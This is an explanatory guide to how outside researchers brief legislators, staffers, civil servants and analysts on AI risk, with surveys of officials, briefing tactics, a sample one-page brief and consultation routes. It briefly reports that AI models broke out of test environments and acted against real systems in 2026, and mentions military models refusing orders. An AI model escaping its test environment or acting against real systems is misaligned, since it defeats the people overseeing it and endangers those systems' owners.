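# Informing governments about AI risk: how outside researchers brief officials, civil servants and intelligence analysts

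## Who decides on AI in government, and what outside researchers bring

Informing governments about AI risk means explaining to officials what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong with it, and what they might do about it. Officials here include legislators, ministers, civil servants, regulators and intelligence analysts. Much of this work falls to outside researchers, who study AI but do not work for the government body they inform. They may work for a university, an institute, a campaign group or an AI company. They usually inform officials through briefings, which are meetings or short documents meant to give an official what they need to understand or decide a matter. Researchers also testify at hearings, answer public consultations and teach courses for staff.

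Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can stop qualifying within months of its release. Superintelligence, which nobody has built, is AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since September 2026 the US executive branch has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general, as in the name of its Super Intelligence Force. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of American security practitioners, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) described artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stage before superintelligence, as human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. It could happen suddenly, or slowly as an organization hands over so many decisions to AI that nobody there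 can take them back.

### Four audiences

Legislators vote on laws and budgets, amend bills and question the executive. They do this for every subject at once, and AI alone raises many issues. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a roundtable of a House Oversight subcommittee in April 2026. Members raised federal workers who feed sensitive data to chatbots, pornographic deepfakes, military models that might refuse a lethal order on moral grounds, energy use, and how a district can attract AI firms. One member asked whether the country was "engineering our own destruction." The panelists were company executives, academics and people who put AI to work in large firms.

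In Washington, staffers do most of the reading and drafting for legislators and committees. They number about 12,000 and their average age is 27, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). In *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says staffers keep coming to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. The bodies that once helped them have shrunk, with committee staff 33 percent below the 1994 level and support agency staff 39 percent below, according to the R Street Institute's *Republicans' cognitive dissonance about Congress*. Congress set up its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, which wrote some 750 reports under a politically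 balanced board of legislators. Congress abolished it in the 1990s, when it cost $22 million a year. A team at the Government Accountability Office has taken over part of its work and grown from 49 people to more than 100. The Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, has a backlog, and when it tried AI on its bill summaries, less than 3 percent of the results met its standards, as its director told a House panel in FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

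Staffers therefore need material that is short and close to finished, such as a page of background, a question for a hearing or the wording of an amendment. Outside researchers, who may take a week to reply to a staffer's email, now compete with chatbots that reply in ten seconds. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an aide to a Florida congresswoman had pasted a chatbot's answer, time stamp included, into the public record of the annual defense bill. "Most staff use it," she wrote. There are also longer formats, such as seminars. The Clerk of the House (2026) has on file a February invitation to an MIT seminar on AI for senior congressional staff.

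British parliamentarians are easier for outsiders to meet in person. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, reports 126 first briefings with parliamentarians and only 14 with staff alone. The member who opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, another campaign group, for helping to prepare it (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Select committees offer a more formal route, where outsiders answer questions in public and the transcript is published. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard two academics, Ethan Mollick and Roman Yampolskiy, in the same session.

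Ministers decide which bills a government introduces, which agency gets money and what position the country takes abroad. They have less time than anyone else in this account, and few have a technical background. They get a page or two that civil servants have condensed, or a meeting that an adviser thought worth half an hour. Company heads get such meetings. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* noted in June 2025 that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind within a few months. The result is often a single careful sentence from the minister. Asked how the British government was preparing for loss of control, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan replied in March 2026 that "many experts" take the possibility seriously and pointed to the research of the government's AI Security Institute, but gave no estimate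 of his own (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Civil servants draft answers like that one. They also run consultations, write the detail of rules and, if they work for a regulator, enforce them. They seldom have the last word on policy, but they can spend weeks on a question that a minister has only minutes for, so they can use long documents such as test results, technical standards and replies to a consultation. Expertise varies greatly between offices. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits so that it could compete with AI companies for staff, but most regulators have no such exemption.

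Intelligence analysts assess threats and developments for decision-makers but do not recommend policy, so a request for a new law is no use to them. They influence decisions through what they report and how much confidence they express in it. An analyst may know a country or a weapon in great depth but know little about machine learning. A useful briefing gives them a claim with a date, a source they can trace and a plain statement of what remains uncertain.

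### Why officials depend on outsiders

A handful of companies hold the most capable models, run many of the tests on them, and employ many of the people who can interpret the results. Many of the others work at universities, institutes and campaign groups. An official who wants to know whether a model can help someone break into a power grid has to ask one of these experts, and usually cannot check the answer.

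When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked US national security practitioners for the biggest gap in their community's understanding of AI, respondents most often named speed ("We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote). Many described a shortage of in-house expertise that leaves the government reliant on vendors, and a policy community "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality." Others pointed out that the government has no independent capacity to test frontier systems, so it takes claims about them on trust. Respondents disagreed about whether the community underrates or overrates AI as a result, and one complained that leaders had dwelt on the risks at the expense of innovation.

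If outside researchers don't fill this gap, others will. Company-sponsored briefings do so in Congress, Transformer reported. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, while Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which has many chip experts and a large commercial interest in the rules on selling chips. *Lost in Translation (2025)*, a paper on how governments consult their citizens about AI, describes officials more generally as relying on the academics and business leaders who developed the technology or invested in it.

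Outsiders without a commercial stake can still have interests of their own. Campaign groups want particular laws, institutes have funders, and some critics say that fellowships that place technologists in congressional offices too often have links to the tech industry. So officials have to ask what kind of help they are being offered and who is paying for it.

### Four roles for an expert, and a disguise

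The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished four roles that researchers can take in relation to policy in his book *The Honest Broker* (2007), and later summarized them online in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*. He calls them ideal types. The pure scientist does research and has no wish to engage with policy. The science arbiter answers an official's questions, but only those that the methods of science can settle. The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one preferred outcome. The honest broker of policy alternatives tries to clarify or widen the range of options and leaves the choice to the official. Pielke compares this last role to a travel website, which lists flights without telling anyone where to go.

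The four roles form a two-by-two grid. One axis is a view of the role of science in society. The other, as a review in American Scientist explains, is a view of democracy. In the view Pielke names after James Madison, politics is a contest of interest groups, and scientists join in like everyone else. In the view he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts serve democracy by clarifying the choices for those who decide.

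Suppose a minister asks: "Should we require tests before a model is released?"

A pure scientist doesn't answer the question, but the minister's office can read her published paper on how reliably such tests detect dangerous abilities.

A science arbiter explains that what officials should do is not a scientific question, and asks them for one that is. They might ask whether today's tests can show if a model would help an amateur attack a computer network, or how often those tests miss an ability that is discovered after release. She then reports the evidence on those points, including where there is none, without recommending a policy.

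An issue advocate who is asked whether to require tests might say yes and hand over a draft clause, or say no because the delay would do more harm than the tests could prevent. Both answers are advocacy, and neither is improper.

An honest broker lays out the minister's options. The government could leave testing to the companies, require them to test and publish the results, have a public body test every model before release, have it test only the most capable models, or allow any release but make companies pay for the harm their models cause. For each option, she explains who would pay, how long it would delay a release and what kinds of danger it would miss.

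An expert who tells a minister that "the science shows we must test before release" is what Pielke calls a stealth issue advocate, someone who hides advocacy behind a façade of science. Research can show that tests catch certain dangers, but whether to require testing also depends on how much delay and expense is worth accepting to avoid those dangers, which is for the minister to judge. A company scientist does the same thing by saying that the science of testing is "not mature enough" for a law.

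Pielke accepts open advocacy. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007), the closing chapter of his book, he credits issue advocates with "a noble role in any democracy." He objects that scientists often advocate while describing themselves as pure scientists or arbiters, and that science then loses its standing as separate from the political camps. He has accused eminent bodies of this. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts his charge that the UN's climate panel slipped policy assumptions into its analysis.

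The scheme is hard to follow in practice. An arbiter who says that the tests "work" has already decided how many misses are tolerable, and a broker who lists five options has left out a sixth. Pielke partly concedes this. He writes that no one person sees every side of an issue, and that both arbitration and honest brokering are best done by a committee, ideally an authoritative one with good connections to policymakers. That advice is awkward for a lone researcher with thirty minutes in a legislator's office, because it rules out the two roles that sound most respectable. The researcher can still be candid about which statements are findings and which are recommendations, and can name the options that other informed people prefer.

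Pielke also allows that brokers are sometimes unnecessary because rival advocates together cover all the options. That is doubtful for AI in Congress, since not every side can afford to send people there. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, described almost exactly Pielke's broker when he told Transformer of the need for "a broker who can balance and help legislators understand what they're not being told."

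### What officials knew and thought

Early surveys found that officials were worried about AI and aware of how little they knew about it. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, YouGov polled 108 British MPs for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). Forty-four percent felt optimistic about AI, and 23 percent felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. In the same poll, 69 percent had no confidence in existing regulators to govern AI, according to Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI*.

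The best evidence from that period concerns American local government. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions of random samples of elected county, municipal and township officials before and after ChatGPT's release, with 524 respondents in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The share expecting AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent. Just over half felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI (52 percent in the paper's summary, 54 in its results section), though most thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. The two surveys reached different people, and Hatz and colleagues say they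 cannot rule out influences other than ChatGPT. The surveys did not cover state or federal officials.

Newer surveys reach people closer to the decisions but have weaker samples. Forty members of the Ohio legislature answered a poll in March 2026, and most already used AI in their work. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) found them undecided about how to regulate it and who should. Congressional aides seem more certain. In HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, 57 percent favored a mix of federal and state rules and 37 percent favored federal rules alone, with almost no difference between the parties. HillFaith doesn't give the number of respondents, so the result deserves little weight.

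The security survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, which ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, gives the fullest recent picture. Of its 111 respondents, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government. Respondents' median guess for the arrival of AGI-like systems was 2032. Their median probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, but answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15 to 75 percent. About a quarter put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050 at 10 percent or higher. A majority put the chance of human extinction within fifty years below 1 percent.

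According to the summary, 61 percent rate the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That figure is based on the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions. Of those, 45 percent put the risk in a higher band than their own limit and 16 percent put it in the same band, so one passage of the report wrongly states that most put it above. The respondents were recruited through professional networks and personal recommendation, and 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, published a call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. The survey is good evidence that serious concern exists among experienced security officials, but it can't show how common that concern is across the government.

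Lawmakers' attention to AI is easy to trace. In May 2023 Senator Josh Hawley said of guardrails for AI, "But what does that mean? I don't know" (Bloomberg Government, *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve*, 2023). Two years later, at a House hearing on competition with China, a congresswoman asked a witness what would happen if a state, including the United States, lost control of a superintelligent system. By mid-2026 legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year, and two members of Congress had circulated an almost 270-page draft framework for frontier models. In July and August, companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and acted against real systems. State attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, and the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked the company for a briefing on what had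 happened.

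## Briefing legislators and their staff

Most briefings of legislators are private, but two people have published detailed accounts of theirs. In May and June 2023 Akash Wasil, then at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers. Later that year, under the name Orpheus, he discussed them with an interviewer called hath in an online dialogue, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by Leticia García Martínez, describes the meetings she held with British legislators for ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. She met members of the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures in roughly equal numbers, and held eight more meetings with staff alone.

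Both wanted lawmakers to take the risk of extinction seriously, and both evaluated their own work. Neither compared different methods, so their advice is based only on their experience.

### Choosing offices

An American congressional office has a chief of staff at the top, then a legislative director, legislative assistants, legislative correspondents, and interns and fellows. The order varies, and in some offices a trusted fellow is the authority on AI. Wasil mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, and a few legislative directors. Staffers introduced him to two members of Congress.

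Staff at about one office in ten told him that their member might introduce an AI bill or take a central part in someone else's. By the end he counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to advance a bill. He thinks finding them was most of what the trip achieved.

One reader of his account, who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018, was astonished that it never mentioned committees or their chairs. The reader thought that a fifth of the members hold more than four fifths of the power, and that members in the less powerful half are the easiest to meet and have staff whose role is to make visitors feel heard. If that is right, an outsider who accepts whatever meetings are offered will mostly see the least influential offices.

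Wasil said that committees are extremely important, especially for anyone pushing a specific bill. Each new bill goes to a committee, which normally settles the text and votes on it before the whole chamber does. The chair decides which bills the committee discusses and for how long. A bill also needs a champion on the committee, because many die when no member treats them as a priority. AI has no committee of its own, so it's hard to predict which one will get an AI bill, but Wasil thought one could narrow the possibilities to one to three committees in each chamber.

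The reader gave no evidence for the figures and acknowledged that power might have moved to party leaders. But Wasil conceded the main point, and he didn't say how many of his meetings were with offices on the relevant committees. His four allies do show that an open invitation can turn up useful people, though it took a dozen or more meetings to find each one. Someone with a bill to promote should start from the committee lists. The easier meetings are good for practice and introductions.

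The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 changed who is on those lists. Democrats won both chambers and take over in January 2027. As Bracy explained in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, they will then be able to issue subpoenas, set hearing agendas and run the sessions in which committees amend bills. Senior Democrats who until now could do little more than write letters will decide what their committees work on.

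Zoe Lofgren of California is likely to lead the House Science Committee, which oversees the federal science agencies. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*, she named AI as one of her three legislative priorities. Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee and wants to "rein in Big Tech." In the Senate, Maria Cantwell of Washington will probably chair the Commerce Committee. Her AI framework includes enforceable standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

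None of these posts is official yet. House Democrats' Steering and Policy Committee recommends chairs, all House Democrats vote on them, and the full House confirms the list when the new Congress opens on 3 January, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). Members of the minority usually keep their committee seats when their party takes over, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*. A researcher can therefore approach Democrats already on a committee without waiting for the final lists.

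Legislators who don't chair committees are also worth briefing. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts plans a bill that would have independent experts evaluate leading models against safety standards, her deputy chief of staff said in AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Her office may want technical help before any committee does.

Republicans still matter to anyone who wants a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) gave Democrats 55 seats there. President Trump can also veto what passes. Some Republicans have proposed their own rules. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reported that Josh Hawley introduced a bill on AI developers' liability. Jay Obernolte wrote a draft framework with Trahan. A hearing requires far less agreement than a law, since a willing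 chair can call one.

Party is a poor guide to what a member of Congress thinks about AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, wants a pause on advanced AI on the first day of the new Congress, while Scott Peters, a Democrat from California, calls the discussion so far "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact." Both will sit in the majority, but they will need different briefings.

### First contact and preparation

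Wasil got his meetings by sending a short mass email to staffers who handled technology. It named his employer, described it in a bullet point or two, and mentioned that he was writing a response to a government consultation on AI accountability. He was impressed by how many staffers replied and attributed this to timing, since AI was getting a lot of attention and few offices had made up their minds about it.

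García Martínez began by picking out parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. That was slow, so she also wrote to people with no known interest and offered them a 45-minute briefing. More of them accepted than she had expected. When someone didn't answer, she politely kept writing. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her for persisting. Neither she nor Wasil says what share of their emails got a reply.

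British legislators have few staff who could look into AI for them. Members of the Commons typically have three to five staffers, many busy with constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some peers have none. García Martínez judged that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through using a chatbot for simple tasks such as help with a speech. Although one staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes," staff knew slightly more than the parliamentarians.

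In 2023 American staffers asked Wasil what a large language model was and how many companies made frontier AI. Those questions are probably rarer now. The Philadelphia Inquirer described an aide who relies on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to recall whom he has contacted about what and to run his office's mail and advertising budget. An aide like that may still not know how companies test models for dangerous abilities, but he will lose patience with a visitor who begins by explaining what a chatbot is, so it helps to ask early what the person already knows.

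Wasil's conditions have also changed because offices now hear about AI from companies, law firms and campaigners, so an email that only offers to explain it hardly stands out. A better email gives the office a reason to reply. It might say: "I study how to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Your committee oversees the agency that does this for the government. Could I have 30 minutes before the first hearing?"

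Before the meeting, the researcher should know which committees the member sits on, which bills they have sponsored and what they have said about AI. Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, is searchable by speaker and keyword, and Congress.gov lists American bills by sponsor. Wasil also rehearsed with policymakers he already knew and asked them for blunt criticism. He later advised people briefing Americans to explain how a proposal serves American interests, because US officials will judge it on that basis. Foreign organizations that argue on behalf of humanity often fail to do this.

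García Martínez tries out new arguments on staffers. They ask more questions than their bosses, admit what they don't understand, and often say directly which parts of a pitch work. She keeps about 80 percent of her pitch fixed and experiments with the rest. Experimenting on staffers is sensible in Westminster, where she could usually see the member as well. In Washington the staffer often decides whether the member hears about the subject, so a researcher is better off trying out a weak argument on a friend first.

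### A thirty-minute meeting

Suppose that in January 2027 a university researcher who studies AI model testing meets a legislative assistant to a member of the House Science Committee. They plan to discuss the federal center that tests frontier models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, and WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how recent changes in leadership and staffing have affected its capacity.

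The researcher asks only that the member write to the center's director with a single question. The member can do this without anyone else's vote. The answer would be useful to both supporters and opponents of mandatory testing, so the researcher doesn't have to take a side on the policy.

| Minutes | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Gives name, employer and funders. States the purpose in a sentence: "I'd like to talk about whether the government can test new AI models in time." Checks how long the assistant really has. |
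| 2–6 | Asks what the office is doing on AI and what it wants to know. Usually the assistant will say "you start," as most staffers did with Wasil. |
| 6–13 | Explains what a test involves, what went wrong in last summer's tests and why speed matters. Pauses twice so that the assistant can interrupt. |
| 13–19 | Answers questions. Says "I don't know" where that is true, writes the question down and promises an answer by a given day. |
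| 19–22 | Hands over the page below and goes through what is uncertain and the main objection. |
| 22–26 | Makes the ask and reads the question aloud. Asks what might stop the office from sending it and who would have to approve it. |
| 26–30 | Agrees on a next step and a date. Asks which member of the committee's own staff should see the page. Leaves a business card. |

Meetings with congressional staff often last only 15 minutes, and a vote or a late start can shorten them further. With ten minutes, the researcher would spend four on the problem, hand over the page and go straight to the request. The page might read as follows.

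> *Can the federal testing center keep up with new AI models?*
>
> The issue: Congress will soon consider bills that would require independent tests of the most capable AI models. Some of that work could fall to CAISSI, the government's testing center.
>
> What we know: Last summer AI companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and acted against real computer systems. OpenAI has proposed mandatory federal tests before release. Under its plan, a company could release a model anyway if the center missed a deadline.
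>
> What we don't know: We don't know how many models the center can test in a year. Experts also have no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of a model.
>
> The main objection: Tests could delay useful products, and the center needs the companies' help to run them.
>
> Our request: We ask Representative ____ to put this question to the center's director in a letter: "With your present staff, how many frontier models can you test in a year, and how long does each test take?"
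>
> Name, employer, funders, telephone number

The assistant can paste the written question straight into a letter. Wasil learned the value of finished wording when staffer after staffer asked whether he had draft legislation for the licensing system he was proposing, and he had none. His response to the consultation ran to more than 20 pages, and he started carrying a printed one-page summary only halfway through his stay. If he did it again, he would bring the summary from the first day, along with business cards and a short draft bill. In his experience, people took a visitor with a draft more seriously. Even if the office rewrites or discards the draft, the staffer has learned exactly what the visitor wants.

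Campaigners plan the half hour differently. Alon Torres's one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet* for American volunteers gives two minutes to opening remarks, five to the prominent people who are worried, seven to key concepts and eight to solutions. That leaves eight minutes for questions, the ask and introductions. A volunteer who keeps to this schedule will talk for most of the meeting, though Torres also tells volunteers not to dominate the conversation.

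Torres wants the office to request briefings from the intelligence community and from ControlAI. He also wants a ban on superintelligence under national security powers and an international treaty. The assistant could arrange the briefings within days, but no single member can deliver the ban or the treaty. Campaigners could reasonably object that a letter to an agency is too small a response to the danger they see, and that asking for so little makes the danger seem minor. The visitor can still say in a sentence what they ultimately want and then ask for one thing the office can do.

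Torres also supplies a four-page document to leave behind, described in *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, that covers expert warnings, AI capabilities, incidents, polls and policy. Nobody seems to have tested whether staffers are more likely to read one page than four. Wasil's experience favors the shorter document, and it also better suits an assistant who will probably have to summarize the meeting for a superior in a few lines.

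### Following up

The researcher should write within a day or two, attach the page, paste the question into the email as plain text and answer anything left open. When Wasil finished his consultation response, he wrote to everyone he had met. He sent personal messages to staffers who had shown strong interest or had offered to share something they were working on. Only a minority later sent him questions, introduced him to colleagues or worked with him on proposals, but he believes most of his effect came through them.

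García Martínez tries to end each meeting by asking whether a colleague might be interested, and she asks for an introduction if she can't reach that person herself. She also writes down the main questions and comments so that she can improve the next briefing. She once took notes so frantically that a parliamentarian grew uneasy, perhaps because what they had said was not meant for wider use. A few key words are enough during the meeting, and fuller notes can wait until afterwards.

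If the office sends the letter, the researcher can offer to help interpret the reply. If the office stops responding, the researcher can reasonably follow up two weeks later with a short message that contains something new, such as the date of a hearing.

### How meetings fail

The failures below come partly from the two accounts and partly from how legislatures work. Most are easy to miss during the meeting.

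| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Mistaking politeness for agreement | The staffer thanks the visitor warmly, then sends no question, document or introduction. |
| Mistaking concern for a plan | "I'm glad someone is working on this." |
| Meeting an office with no hold on the matter | The staffer agrees with everything, but the bill is before a committee on which the member has no seat. |
| Making no ask, or several | "Keep us posted." Afterwards the staffer can't say what the visitor wanted. |
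| Bringing an idea without wording | "Do you have draft legislation?" |
| Assuming too much knowledge | The staffer nods but asks nothing, or asks about something the visitor thought was already clear. |
| Leaving a hidden assumption alone | "That won't happen," with no reason given. |
| Letting a comparison take over | Ten minutes go by on the safety of bridges. |
| Making a claim that fails a simple check | The staffer corrects a figure, or checks it later and stops replying. |

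Politeness is a poor guide to whether a meeting went well, because both sides have reason to enjoy it. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians and their staff won't tell a visitor that the idea is stupid or the meeting a waste of time, and Wasil says the same of congressional staffers. García Martínez looks instead for actions that require some commitment, such as an introduction, an offer to sponsor an event in Parliament, or public support for the campaign, which about one in three of the lawmakers gave. Even an introduction can be a polite way to pass a visitor on, so the researcher should check whether the second person does anything.

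Many of the staffers Wasil met seemed truly worried about extinction but had no intention of working on it and didn't expect their member to. Giving these staffers more evidence of danger won't help much. The researcher can instead ask them for something smaller, or for the name of a colleague whose job covers the issue.

When a legislator's objection rests on a hidden assumption, the briefer should ask a question about it. One parliamentarian told García Martínez that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks, since "that is what boards are for!" She suggests asking whether boards always manage to prevent harm. If the parliamentarian had said only that the danger was exaggerated, García Martínez could have spent the rest of the meeting on evidence that didn't address the real doubt.

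Torres's cheat sheet shows how easily a weak claim gets into a briefing. If someone objects that experts disagree, volunteers are told to reply that the disagreement is only over how large the risk is and how soon it will come, and that even the lowest estimate is 10 percent. That is wrong, since most of the security practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put the chance of extinction far lower. The sheet also mislabels ControlAI's British briefings as "congressional." A staffer who spots either error has good reason to doubt the rest of the briefing.

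### Testimony and markups

In a private meeting, a legislator can ask a basic question, express a doubt or suggest an idea without it appearing in a transcript. García Martínez found that parliamentarians valued the chance to ask what they called "silly questions." Formal testimony lacks that freedom but creates a public record that journalists, courts and other legislators can quote.

The researcher also doesn't control the agenda at a hearing. The chair sets the subject, and committee staff pick most of the witnesses. In the US House, an outside witness normally sends a written statement in advance, summarizes it aloud in about five minutes and then answers questions from members, who have five minutes each. Members often use their time to make their own points. The researcher from the worked example could put the evidence on testing, with its gaps, into the written statement, where there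 is room for it. But a member may then ask, "Should we require these tests, yes or no?" A researcher who came to report findings has to decide beforehand how to answer, because whatever they say will be on the record.

Hearings on AI will probably become more frequent in 2027. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath, AsiaOne reported. Committees that question executives will need advice from people with no stake in the companies on which answers to question further. A researcher can provide much of this help without testifying, by giving committee staff two or three good questions the week before the hearing.

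Outside researchers can also write a markup, a copy of a proposal with comments on each provision. In Congress, the word usually means the session in which a committee amends a bill. Khan (2026) wrote *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. It came out on 18 June, sixteen days after the blueprint, and reprints OpenAI's text with her analysis in boxes between the provisions. Khan asked what it would take to make the blueprint work, while other commentators had mostly asked why OpenAI wrote it.

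She found three main problems with OpenAI's plan. It would override state AI laws, and if Congress did that before the federal tests and auditors existed, there would be a period with neither state laws nor federal checks. Key terms such as "severe risk" are undefined, though the rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability depend on them. The federal tester could not block a release, and once a deadline passed, a company could go ahead even if the tests weren't finished.

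The comments on single provisions are more useful to someone drafting a bill. OpenAI proposed that companies publish reports on how they test their models, with "appropriate redactions." Khan considers this the easiest part to implement, because companies already publish such reports and California and the European Union have templates for them. But she points out that the company would both write the report and choose what to leave out, and that the yearly audit wouldn't check the omissions. She wants the law to state what a report must contain, how often it is due, where companies file it and who settles disputes over redactions. A regulator would get the full version in confidence.

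A markup takes much longer to read than one page, and only an office already working on the proposal is likely to read it. The format also limits the researcher to subjects someone else chose. Khan deals with this by noting what OpenAI left out of its definition of safety, including privacy, discrimination and fraud. She also compares the blueprint with a framework Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. An office that disliked OpenAI's version of that clause could start from Anthropic's instead.

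## Informing ministers, departments and regulators

Khan's comments on OpenAI's blueprint would interest a department as much as a congressional office, but the department would have more work to do, because civil servants have to find out whether a proposal is lawful and affordable before their minister decides. A legislator can promote a proposal and leave those questions to others.

British civil servants ask a minister for a decision in a paper called a submission. In a few pages, it sets out the decision, the options, a recommendation and the deadline. Before the minister sees it, lawyers check the powers it relies on, finance officials check the costs, and other departments may object. Officials call this process clearance, and most governments have some version of it. Any of these readers can cut a sentence, and few of them will have met the researcher whose evidence supports it.

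A civil servant can't do much with a single preferred policy, because the submission to the minister needs alternatives, including doing nothing, with a rough cost for each. It also has to show whether the department could act under an existing law, since a new one may take years. A rough answer that arrives before the submission is sent is more useful than a better one a month later.

Suppose a department must advise its minister by 15 March on whether AI companies should have to report loss-of-control incidents, and a researcher writes that "it would be reckless to let companies go on marking their own homework." That sentence might work at a hearing, but a government lawyer would delete it. The table below would be more useful to the department. Its staffing and time estimates are invented, and a real researcher would have to explain the source of theirs.

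| Option | Legal basis | Cost to government | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave reporting voluntary | None needed | Almost nothing | Companies choose what to disclose |
| Extend the existing rules on reporting cyberattacks | Current law, if it covers AI developers | Three staff to read the reports | Misses incidents that damage no network |
| Create a new duty to report | A new act | Fifteen staff and a secure database | Two years before the first report |

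The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows that a narrow document can be useful. It covers one commitment in the EU's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), on who inside a company is responsible for managing the gravest risks. The analysis considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule, then compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for companies and a checklist that an official could check a company's paperwork against.

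### Ways in

The times below are typical and vary between countries.

| Route | Who starts it | How long it takes | What it can change | What it costs the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation or request for information | The department | Four to twelve weeks to reply, then months until a decision | Definitions, thresholds and procedures in a draft | Days or weeks of unpaid work |
| Chief scientific adviser | Either side | Days in a crisis, months for a review | Which evidence reaches the minister | A short note and some calls, usually unpaid |
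| Expert panel | The department, by open call or invitation | Up to a year to join, then a term of one or more years | Official advice, and sometimes enforcement | Regular work for little or no pay, public disclosure of interests, confidentiality |
| Commissioned research | The department, by tender or grant call | Months to win, months or years to finish | The tests and methods officials use | Time spent on bids, and a question someone else chose |
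| Secondment or fellowship | The researcher applies, or two employers agree | Months to arrange, then usually one or two years | Drafts, before outsiders see them | Time away from research, limits on speaking |
| Meeting with a minister | Either side | Weeks or months to arrange, half an hour to hold | What the minister asks civil servants to look into | Preparation, with a high chance of refusal |

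In the United States, a "request for information" is usually an open call for comments, but under the EU's AI Act it is a binding demand to a company, and researchers can't reply to it. The Commission first used that power on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Consultations are open to everyone, so a response can easily get lost. The first UN dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 1,500 written contributions, according to Alliancy's *Gouvernance mondiale de l’IA*. A response is more likely to be used if it answers the numbered questions and offers replacement wording. The Future of Life Institute went through the EU's draft rules for a scientific panel article by article. It recommended that a simple majority of members be enough to issue a formal warning, and the final rules allow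 this. It also wanted 29 of the seats open to people of any nationality, but the final rules reserve four fifths of the panel for Europeans, which leaves at most 12 seats for everyone else. Nobody has shown that the institute's comments led to the majority rule. Both points concern procedure, which a department can still change late. By the time it publishes a draft, it has usually settled the main policy, so a researcher who disagrees with that policy should talk to the civil servants months earlier.

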